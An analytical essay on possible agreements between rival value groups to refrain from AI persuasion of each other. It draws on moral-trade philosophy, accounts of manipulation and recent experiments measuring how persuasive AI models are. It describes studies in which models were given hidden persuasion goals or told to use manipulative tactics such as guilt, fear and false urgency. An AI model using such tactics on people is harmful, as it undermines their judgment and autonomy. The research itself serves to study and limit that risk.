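# Agreements between rival value groups not to use AI persuasion on each other

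## Moral trade and the idea of a mutual promise not to persuade

A moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that each side considers an improvement by its own standards. Both sides gain because they disagree about what is right or good, just as two children can both gain from swapping packed lunches because their tastes differ. Rival groups could make such a trade by promising not to use powerful AI systems to change each other's values.

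A value faction is a group that can act together and whose members share moral aims that conflict with another group's. AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe, want or value, through argument, other kinds of influence, or both. In a restraint agreement, two or more value factions each give up some use of AI persuasion on the others.

The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the general idea in *Moral Trade* (2015) with a story about two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that help the global poor, and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. Victoria agrees to start giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. Neither would have made the change for its own sake, but each thinks the two changes together are well worth making. Either can end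 the deal at any time, and they trust each other enough to check in only once a year.

Ord defines moral trade more broadly than this story suggests, as any trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This includes Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat, where the stranger gains only money. Ord uses "pure moral trade" only for cases in which both parties see the result as morally better, and a restraint agreement would have to be a trade of this kind.

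### Opponents who stand down together

Unlike Victoria and Paul, who care about different things, the two people in Ord's second story want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will roughly cancel out. Rebecca and Christopher both think well of the anti-poverty charity Oxfam and would rather it receive $2,000 than have $1,000 spent on each side of the bill, so they send the money to Oxfam.

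Ord came up with the gun-control version, but the general scheme is older. A commenter under Eric Neyman's *Getting money out of politics and into charity* recalls discussing it in 2009. In 2012, Eric Zolt, a tax law professor, and two co-founders tried to build it as a website called Repledge. Zolt's *Repledge Advisory Opinion Request* (2015) describes a meeting place where supporters of opposing candidates "can agree to refrain from making political contributions". In an example from the US Federal Election Commission's (FEC) *AO 2015-08* (2015), members pledge $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the opponent, so $1,400 goes to charities and the remaining $300 goes to the first candidate.

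Repledge never ran. The FEC's commissioners could not agree on an opinion in *AO 2012-08* (2012). They approved the plan in 2015, but it still faced other obstacles, and accounts of these differ. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in an early draft of *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, blames a lack of funds and cites the founder's estimate of $2 million. Neyman, who spoke to two of the founders, heard that the main problem was legal, because the parties would probably sue anyone who took their donors' money, whatever the FEC had ruled.

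This is the closest parallel to a restraint agreement because both sides give up trying to win other people over. Both do so because their efforts mostly offset each other.

The trade can still be worthwhile when the two sides disagree a good deal about whose campaign is more effective. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each believe that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then thinks that giving $1,000 to each side's campaign leaves their own side ahead by the equivalent of $500, while the trade would give $2,000 to Oxfam instead. They should still trade if they value a dollar to Oxfam more than a quarter of a dollar to their own lobbyists. Ord adds in a footnote that people may overrate their own campaign because they think their arguments are stronger. This matters more for AI persuasion than for gun lobbying, because rival factions that are each sure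 they are right will tend to expect a better persuader to favor the truth, and therefore their own side.

A restraint agreement differs from Rebecca and Christopher's trade in three ways. They stop paying to influence a vote in Congress but remain free to argue with each other, whereas in a restraint agreement each side stops trying to influence the other. The benefit also has a different source. Rebecca and Christopher's original gifts cancelled out, so the whole benefit of their trade comes from giving the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Two factions that stop persuading each other may free up some money and computing power, but the larger benefit, if there is one, would have to be that neither has its values changed by means it objects to. Finally, persuasion, unlike money, has no agreed unit for matching one side's restraint against the other's.

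### The parts of a restraint agreement

*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research group concerned with future suffering), opens with a contest between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. Suppose two such factions exist. Faction A wants people to leave wild nature alone, including predators and parasites. Faction B wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means remaking whole ecosystems. Each has an organization that can sign a contract for its members and an AI system that could win over a fair number of the other faction's members. The two systems start out about equally good at this.

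An agreement between them needs the same parts as the one between Victoria and Paul. The terms for A and B are only illustrative.

| Part | Victoria and Paul | Factions A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | Two friends | Two organized factions and their members |
| What each gives up | Victoria, 1 percent of her income; Paul, meat | AI campaigns aimed at the other faction's members |
| Baseline | Victoria gives about $100 a year to poverty charities; Paul eats meat most of the time | Both factions run such campaigns |
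| Duration | Until either one ends it | Ten years |
| Penalty | The other stops too | The other faction resumes its campaigns, and the cheater loses a deposit |

The baseline, which Ord calls the default, is what each side would do, or would be entitled to do, without an agreement. It determines which deals are possible, because a party will refuse any deal that it ranks below its baseline. If restraint alone would leave A worse off than its baseline, B could add a side payment, meaning something beyond the restraint itself that makes the agreement worth signing. In Ord's version, one party redirects some of its charitable giving to a cause the other prefers.

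Nobody can observe what a party would have done without the trade. Victoria has to trust that Paul was not about to give up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and thinks contract law cannot supply it. A new charity, DuelGood, ran into this problem when it asked for comments on its plan to redirect opposing political donations to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. A commenter under DuelGood's *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations to GiveWell* pointed out that someone who already meant to give to GiveWell, and who mildly favored gun rights, could use the service to cancel a stranger's gift to a gun safety group while giving up nothing. DuelGood had not thought of this and promised to warn its donors. Faction B could similarly announce a huge persuasion campaign that it never meant to run, then ask A for a concession to drop it. B might even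 build the system just to get a concession for giving it up. Ord worries about a similar case, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope that someone else will pay them to stop.

A and B would find it harder than two friends to settle how long their agreement should last. If Paul goes back to meat, Victoria stops donating, and she has lost little. But if A breaks the agreement and converts a tenth of B's members in a month, B can resume its own campaigns only when it is too late to undo the damage, because the converts may not want to come back. A right to leave at any moment could therefore wreck an agreement about persuasion, even though it does Victoria and Paul almost no harm.

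Cheating may also be more effective the more closely everyone else complies. *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, a critique of a later donation-matching platform, describes an extreme case in which two campaigns each have $1 billion, nearly all of it pledged to the platform. The two sides' pledges cancel out and the money goes to charity. A single donor then gives $1 million directly to one side, and this is the only money spent on advertising. Similarly, if B kept its promise, an AI campaign by A would face no competing campaign.

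So the penalty has to deter cheating even when the chance of getting caught is small. Ord suggests escrow, in which each party deposits money in advance and forfeits it if it breaks the deal. Political pressure can sometimes be a deterrent instead. Sitaraman (2016) describes the "People's Pledge", a self-enforcing contract between the Brown and Warren campaigns in the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race. It succeeded in keeping third-party money out of television, radio and internet advertising in what was then the most expensive Senate race in history. The two campaigns went on fighting each other by every other means. That is encouraging for A and B, who would also want to limit one kind of influence without ending the argument. It is also a reminder that a faction's allies can persuade people on its behalf without being bound by the agreement.

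### Terms kept for advantage and terms kept on principle

A and B could have two different reasons for keeping their promise. Ord takes the distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls. In a modus vivendi, each side keeps the terms because it benefits from doing so, while in an overlapping consensus, each side endorses them for its own moral reasons. Ord applies the distinction to alliances, such as a utilitarian and a Hindu campaigning together for vegetarianism, and not to moral trade, but it can easily be applied there too.

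Suppose A and B sign only because their AI systems are evenly matched. Then the agreement is a modus vivendi, and A's reason for keeping it weakens on the day A's system pulls well ahead. Now suppose instead that both factions think it wrong to change people's values by going around their judgment. A then has a reason to hold back even when it would win. This second agreement looks much sturdier. It also looks less like a trade, because a faction with that conviction would presumably hold back without any agreement, and B would be paying for something it already had. (B might still want the promise in writing, since it cannot see into A's conscience.)

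Pelc's account of moral preferences suggests that the modus vivendi version would be under strain from the start. In ordinary trade, differences in taste are useful. Someone who likes blueberries is glad to meet someone who prefers raspberries, because they can swap. Moral preferences are different, Pelc argues, because they concern how other people behave. A vegetarian who trades with a meat eater would still prefer that the meat eater had been vegetarian all along. Even with a perfect market in moral trades, each side would prefer a world in which everyone agreed with it and there was nothing to trade.

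Pelc uses this to separate moral trade from ordinary trade. Suppose a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days. Both gain morally, but neither cares whether the other observes the day, so Pelc counts the swap as ordinary trade. The swap still seems to fit Ord's definition, which explicitly includes people whose duties cover only their own conduct or their own family. Pelc's stricter test is more useful for A and B because it distinguishes a faction that wants only to keep its own members faithful from one that wants everyone to live by its values. The first loses little by leaving the other side alone, while the second gives up a great deal.

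Pelc does not discuss AI persuasion, but the argument implies a problem for restraint agreements. A faction of the second kind would rather convert its rivals than trade with them. By joining an agreement, it would give up a tool for converting them in order to secure its second choice. It would do so only if it feared losing the contest, or if it cared about how people come to hold their values as well as which values they hold.

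The best evidence on whether people would accept such a bargain is indirect. Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine having $100 for a political cause and meeting someone with $100 for the opposite cause. About 86 percent said they would agree to send both sums to charity when the causes were the two main parties, and 73 percent when the issue was abortion. In a second survey, of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 83 percent agreed. These rates are high, but the money was imaginary, and giving up $100 of campaign spending is much easier than giving up the chance to convert one's opponents. Agreement was also lower among strong partisans (78 percent) than among moderate ones (88 percent), and strong partisans are more like the people who would run a faction. A quarter of the first sample said their main reservation was that they did not trust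 the other person to keep the deal.

Pelc also expected people to be more willing to trade with a strongly committed opponent, reasoning that such an opponent gives up more. But the figures were nearly the same, at 83 percent for a strong opponent and 82 percent for a moderate one. Pelc suggests that dislike of strong partisans offset the extra gain. A simpler explanation is that, in Pelc's own model, a person's payoff depends on how much the opponent donates, not on how strongly the opponent feels. Similarly, B has much more reason to care how effective A's campaigns are than how painful A finds it to stop them.

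Very little writing addresses this exact agreement. The *Moral trade* page on the Effective Altruism Forum lists pieces on diet, antibiotic resistance, political donations and cooperation with aliens, but no title about mutual restraint in persuasion. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the proposal in only a few lines, in which two people, Alice and Bob, agree to avoid some kinds of manipulation. Any assessment of it therefore has to rely mostly on related work, and deserves less confidence than that work does.

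Whether A and B should sign depends on which kinds of persuasion they would give up, since neither wants to ban all argument, and on how strong AI persuasion is. It also depends on when both would gain, and on whether respect for persons already forbids what they propose to give up. If it does, two further questions are whether a breach by A releases B, and whether either side may demand something in return for restraint it already owes. Past truces between rivals offer some guide to whether such promises last, and much depends on whether each side could check that the other is complying. The stakes are largest for the long reflection, a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps.

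## What the parties would give up

Factions A and B both want to keep arguing about whether people should intervene in nature to help wild animals, so they have to decide which kinds of AI persuasion to give up. An obvious line to draw is between rational persuasion and manipulation.

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgment or exploiting its weaknesses. Definitions of both vary. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats manipulation as hidden influence, which interferes with someone's decision without that person noticing. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change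 what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It calls an output manipulative if it is likely to do this by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making.

Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation has to be intentional, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues consider only an output's likely effects. A test based on likely effects would work better for A and B. A's leaders might tell their system to win over B's members and never find out which tactics it used. If manipulation required intent, they could truthfully deny having manipulated anyone.

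El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite good studies on exercise and also shame a client about their body. An AI system arguing with A's members could mix reasons and shame just as easily, perhaps in one sentence.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), sorts most accounts into three groups. Each fits some clear cases well and others poorly.

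On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The standard example is subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine. But nagging seems manipulative to many people, and a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone doesn't bypass the parent's reason, since the parent knows exactly what is going on. The view that manipulation is hidden influence has trouble with the same case. Susser and colleagues accept that open pressure of this kind isn't manipulation. They argue that if you can resist it and give in anyway, bad reasons have persuaded you, and if you can't resist it, someone has coerced you. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence would be too broad, because it would include dressing up for a job interview.

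Other philosophers see manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or some other faulty state of mind, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous. Emotional blackmail is hard to fit into this account, because someone who threatens to end a friendship unless they get their way may be telling the truth.

The pressure account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, so it fits emotional blackmail well. A doctor applies this kind of pressure by making clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. But the account leaves out Iago, one of the most famous manipulators in literature, because he attaches no penalty to Othello's disobedience when he plants the handkerchief.

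The trickery account of manipulation creates a difficulty for rival factions that Noggle does not discuss. Suppose B shows A's members a film of hyenas eating a wildebeest alive, so that they will feel guilty about leaving nature alone. B thinks the guilt is fitting and A thinks it is misplaced. Some trickery theorists say that inducing an emotion is manipulative only if the person inducing it thinks it is misplaced, so B's sincere campaigners could never manipulate anyone this way. Others say it is manipulative only if the emotion really is misplaced. A and B would then have to settle their moral dispute before they could tell whether B had broken the agreement.

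One response is to combine the accounts. The philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and the definition at the start of this section is similar. Noggle objects that such definitions do not explain what deception and pressure have in common, but A and B can do without that explanation. Some theorists, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, think an approximate definition is good enough for practical purposes. The factions could simply list the tactics they object to.

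### How much influence a ban on manipulation would leave

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of this kind, with eight tactics that include appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. Across nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, some participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side of a question. Others read static cards slanted the same way. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In others, they instead told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

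On public policy, the domain closest to a dispute about values, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a listed tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it did not. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did, but their influence did not differ significantly. So a ban on the eight tactics might remove most of them while barely reducing the model's influence. But instructions to manipulate did make the model better at strengthening people's views about investments and at reversing their views about health supplements.

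Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them that it is in their interests, and that this is easiest when it is true. An AI system could be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the listener and whoever runs the system. AI could therefore become at least as persuasive as honest appeals to interest allow, which Binder thinks is likely to be well beyond human ability.

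Binder compares such a persuader to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares and keeps the difference in price. There may be few useful deals between any two people, but someone who knows what everyone wants can arrange trades among many people and keep part of the gain from each. Lyndon Johnson did this as Democratic leader in the US Senate, where he treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, helped senators swap into seats they preferred, and gained influence from each swap. An AI system could do the same for millions of people. Each person might be better off accepting a deal, yet prefer that the system not become so powerful. A person who refused alone would lose the deal and hardly slow the system down.

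Johnson is a mixed example of honest persuasion. By Binder's own account he also harassed senators, who knew they might lose favors if they displeased their leader, and some of that would be manipulation under the pressure account. Binder's conclusion also doesn't quite match the worry of A and B, because it is about getting people to act, and a good deal can change what people do without changing what they value. B could offer A's members better jobs and cheaper medicine without convincing any of them that predators are a moral problem. B might not need to convince them, because if enough of them come to depend on B's system, A may lose their time, money and votes while their values stay the same, and a ban on manipulation would not prevent that.

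### Four possible clauses

Christiano's brief proposal leaves the exact terms open. The four clauses below are illustrative, and run from narrow to broad:

- **Truth clause:** no deception.
- **Optimization clause:** no messages optimized by AI to change values.
- **Invitation clause:** no AI-assisted approach to the other side's members unless they ask.
- **Silence clause:** no contact on questions of value.

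The truth clause forbids lies, invented evidence and fake identities, but permits any true argument, however one-sided. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule. The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to about 4.6 points, while arguing against the theory remained about as effective as before.

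One added instruction greatly reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Some of the remaining effect may have come from false claims, since 5.9 percent of claims in the pro-conspiracy conversations were still clearly false, down from 22.8 percent. Carefully selected true claims can also mislead, which is how a faction would evade the clause.

The truth clause would probably restrain A and B much less than it restrained GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues' automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the conspiracy theories false, so a rule against falsehood ruled out many of the arguments for them. But A and B could agree on how many fawns starve each winter and still disagree about whether to feed them.

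The optimization clause governs how a faction produces a message. B could still use AI to check spelling, look up research or draft a leaflet. It could not generate thousands of leaflets, measure which ones changed the values of A's members and send out the most effective, or train a system on the results. The clause avoids the argument over what counts as manipulation. It also covers a case that Noggle raises, in which an algorithm tries many kinds of content, keeps whatever works and ends up with manipulative material that no human chose.

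B could evade a ban on optimizing AI to change A's values by optimizing for something else. A system that maximizes the time A's members spend reading, or the number who come to a meeting, may also change their values. B could also ask its system what moves A's members and have volunteers write the letters by hand. El-Sayed and colleagues' study of AI persuasion covers AI text that a person passes on word for word, but not general advice on how to persuade. A clause with the same boundary would let B use AI advice to coach many volunteers.

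The invitation clause would prohibit even honest, unoptimized messages if AI helped deliver them and the recipient had not asked for them. B's volunteers could still knock on doors without AI, and its assistant could answer anyone who came with a question. The clause is weak because it depends on what counts as asking. B could run advertisements inviting questions, or bury a request for moral discussion in the terms of a useful app. By Binder's argument, people will also turn to a system that is known for solving their problems, which makes this weakness worse. The clause also doesn't cover people who belong to neither faction, and both sides would have strong reasons to use their best systems on them.

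The silence clause permits trade and practical cooperation but forbids moral argument, including argument between humans. It is the simplest clause to state, but it requires the parties to give up the most. Each side would lose the chance to learn from the other that it is wrong. The parties could also evade the clause through practical business, since a nature documentary or a job at a wildlife charity can convey a moral outlook without stating one. A narrower rule would let individuals opt out of hearing moral arguments. Noggle thinks it goes too far to keep offering rational arguments to a person who has made clear that they are unwelcome, though this does not seem to be manipulation. A and B could forbid this and still let their willing members talk.

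### Hard cases

The table applies each clause to five cases. All four clauses cover only persuasion aimed at the other faction's members.

| Case | Truth | Optimization | Invitation | Silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI picks a true argument from a million because it works on this listener | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the listener asked | Forbidden |
| An AI translator also improves the rhetoric | Allowed | Depends on its training | Forbidden if nobody asked for the message | Forbidden |
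| A faction's assistant answers a rival's sincere question | Allowed | Allowed if the answer is not tuned to convert | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A novel or film with a moral outlook | Allowed | Forbidden if tuned to change values | Unclear | Forbidden if it takes up the dispute |
| A faction uses AI to school its own children | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The argument picked from a million candidates is the hardest to classify. It is true, it may be a good argument, and the listener is free to reject it, so by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition it could well be rational persuasion. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case. Your friends know that you want to drink less and that you worry about your weight, so they secretly agree to post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation because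 your friends hid their plan to influence you, even though the articles are true and you end up doing what you think best.

On that view, B could fix the problem by telling listeners how it chose the argument. This would help, but probably not enough. A search that keeps whatever works will keep good arguments, but also ones that succeed because of a quirk in the listener. Suppose one of A's members once found a dying fawn on a walk and never got over it. The search might settle on a true story about a fawn, and that member might be moved by it even after B explained the method. A good teacher also chooses examples to suit a student, but would drop one that persuaded the student for the wrong reason, whereas B's search would keep it.

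The translator case shows that the invitation clause can be too strict. If A and B speak different languages, a ban on AI-assisted messages would stop an ordinary member of A from sending a friend in B even a plain translation of a letter. The optimization clause leaves it unclear whether the translator is allowed, because its makers may have trained it to produce text that readers like without intending to change anyone's values. A simple fix would be to let the reader's side run the translator, since B would have no reason to make A's letters more persuasive.

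Only the silence clause requires an assistant to refuse to answer a rival's sincere question, which would be absurd. It is harder to decide where the answer should stop. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in small steps that people may not notice. A question about why A opposes killing predators could lead to a year of friendly conversation, all of which the person technically invited. The factions could require the assistant to answer what the person asked and then leave the subject until the person brings it up again.

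Art needs some kind of exemption. Noggle suggests that playing on an audience's emotions in a drama is not wrong at all, although the same technique might be wrong elsewhere. People who buy a ticket expect to be moved, but they don't expect B to have tested 10,000 endings to find the one that converts the most members of A. An exemption for art that leaves the optimization clause in force would protect nearly all existing novels and films, but not a drama optimized in this way.

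None of the clauses covers schooling, because it looks like a private matter. But if A and B stop competing for each other's members, they may put more effort into keeping their own. A could use a very persuasive AI tutor to make sure none of its children ever find B's view attractive. B would then lose people it might have won by honest argument. B could ask for a clause on internal persuasion, but few factions would sign one, because it would give their rival a say in how their own children are taught.

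### Human deliberation as a standard

A and B could instead judge an AI system by how it changes people's views overall. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing AI influence with the results of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. This comparison would appeal to rival factions because they could agree that deliberation is a fair way to move opinion without agreeing on which way it should move.

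Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

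The conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. This was true for proposals on both American politics and AI chatbots, but there was no sign of it among the people who talked about travel. About 44 percent of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. An assistant that answers a rival's sincere question may therefore change that person's mind without trying to.

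The AI conversations only partly matched the original polls. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points on scales from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not confirm this.

To use the method, A and B would first need to hold a deliberative poll of their own members. They would have to agree on the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of materials is neutral. The existing data would not help much. The proposals in *DeliberationBench* cover topics such as wind power, ranked-choice voting and the corporate tax rate, and more than half concern how chatbots should behave. None requires people to reconsider their deepest values, and it is quite possible that deliberation works differently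 for those values.

Persuasion can also move opinions in the same direction as deliberation but much further. Suppose deliberation moves A's members 0.2 points toward B on one question and 0.4 on another, while B's system moves them 1 point and 2 points. The two sets of changes correlate perfectly, but those caused by B's system are five times as large. A and B would therefore need to limit the size of the changes as well. Even then, a system could produce the right average change by manipulating people who would have changed their minds for good reasons if given the chance.

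Hewitt and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as a target for optimization, which is the most serious objection to making it a treaty standard. A binding standard would give each faction a strong reason to optimize for it. B could train its system to match the deliberative results on every tested question and to convert A's members on untested ones. A mismatch can also be innocent, since an AI system might supply a good argument that the deliberators missed. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences case by case, and A and B could adopt that as a rule. If one side's system shifted people's views far from the deliberative results, the other side could demand an inquiry, but would still have to show which clause the system had broken.

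## How strong AI persuasion is now

A and B have little reason to negotiate over these clauses if their AI systems can't change many minds, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. In experiments, AI now persuades people better than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do, but there is little sign that it has persuaded many people in elections or online influence campaigns.

The early experiments showed no advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of 17,422 participants that compared language models with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. But results varied widely between studies, and the models were old, ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve comparisons also used a single written message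 instead of a conversation. AI did better in conversations once the analysis adjusted for model and topic, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that they had too few studies to rely on this.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that tested newer models in conversation. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

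The AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade by giving information. All the human groups except the random online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
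| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain of 1 point was too small to distinguish from chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's first four leads come from an estimate that pools the experiments, which is why the debaters' figure there is 4.6.)

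When the researchers held the AI to roughly human message length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, it had written 294 words in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds over each.

The likely explanation is the number of factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, so something else associated with making many claims could explain part of the effect.

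In the fourth experiment, which used real money, people talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research group Forethought, points out that such small donations may not predict larger ones well.

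Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. So if B talked to each of A's members once, the effect would probably be small a year later. Whether repeated conversations would build on each other is still unknown, and may be the most important question for A and B.

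### Voters, facts and accuracy

A national election is a harder test of AI persuasion than a policy question, because many people have never thought much about a given policy and their opinions may be easy to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people exchange a few rounds of messages with an AI that argued for a leading candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, these conversations moved preferences by about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that effect remained some 41 days later. The immediate effect was about 10 points in Canada and in Poland before their 2025 elections.

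These effects are large for politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025), a press release on the study. A rule that B must announce its intention to persuade A's members might therefore protect them less than A hopes.

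The AI persuaded people mostly by using facts and evidence. When Lin and colleagues stopped it from doing so, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. Its statements were mostly accurate, with a median score of 90 out of 100, though those supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries. But its accuracy did not predict how persuasive it was. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were wrong.

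*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg with 76,977 participants and 19 models, did find a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Vargiu and Nai report that its most persuasive configuration moved opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at first, but was also less accurate. These results are compatible, because an AI that makes as many claims as it can will get more of them wrong, even if the errors aren't what persuades people.

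This is another problem for the truth clause. There are many true claims on both sides of an ordinary policy question, and an AI can produce dozens of them in 15 minutes.

The optimization clause looks more useful. In the 2025 study, training a model to persuade made it up to 50 percent more effective. Personalization has mattered much less. Lin and colleagues saw no significant loss in persuasion when the AI stopped personalizing its arguments, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This is mildly reassuring about an AI that picks one true argument from a million to suit its listener, although tailoring a message to someone's views or background is much cruder than that.

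### The 2026 midterms and influence operations

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for similar effects outside the laboratory and finds no evidence of them. Tadepalli first considers the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Tadepalli writes that Republicans did about 90 percent of this spending and lost badly, but Deck reports that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads, which may not have accounted for 90 percent of the spending.

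The ads are a poor test of the experimental results because a video, even one made with AI, can't answer a viewer's objections or supply 37 claims on request. Campaigns may also have used the technology badly. Republican strategists quoted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) said that campaigns were still learning how to use it.

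Chatbots that text voters are much closer to what the researchers tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes agents that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Few voters want to talk to them:

- In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group supporting Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, Wisconsin Public Radio reported, or about 1 percent.
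- Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied.
- A partner at a texting firm gives a rate of 5 to 10 percent in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. But the same partner says the firm sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. The two figures could both be right if each voter got several texts.

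If everyone who replied in Wisconsin had moved by 13 points, about as far as people moved in the experiments, the average shift across all 1.1 million voters would be about 0.12 points. This is probably an overestimate, since many of those who replied won't have stayed for a 14-minute conversation. Response rates also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Measuring that would require comparing the voters who got texts with similar voters who didn't.

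Tadepalli's broadest argument is that if AI messages had been winning people over, there should have been a late swing toward the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

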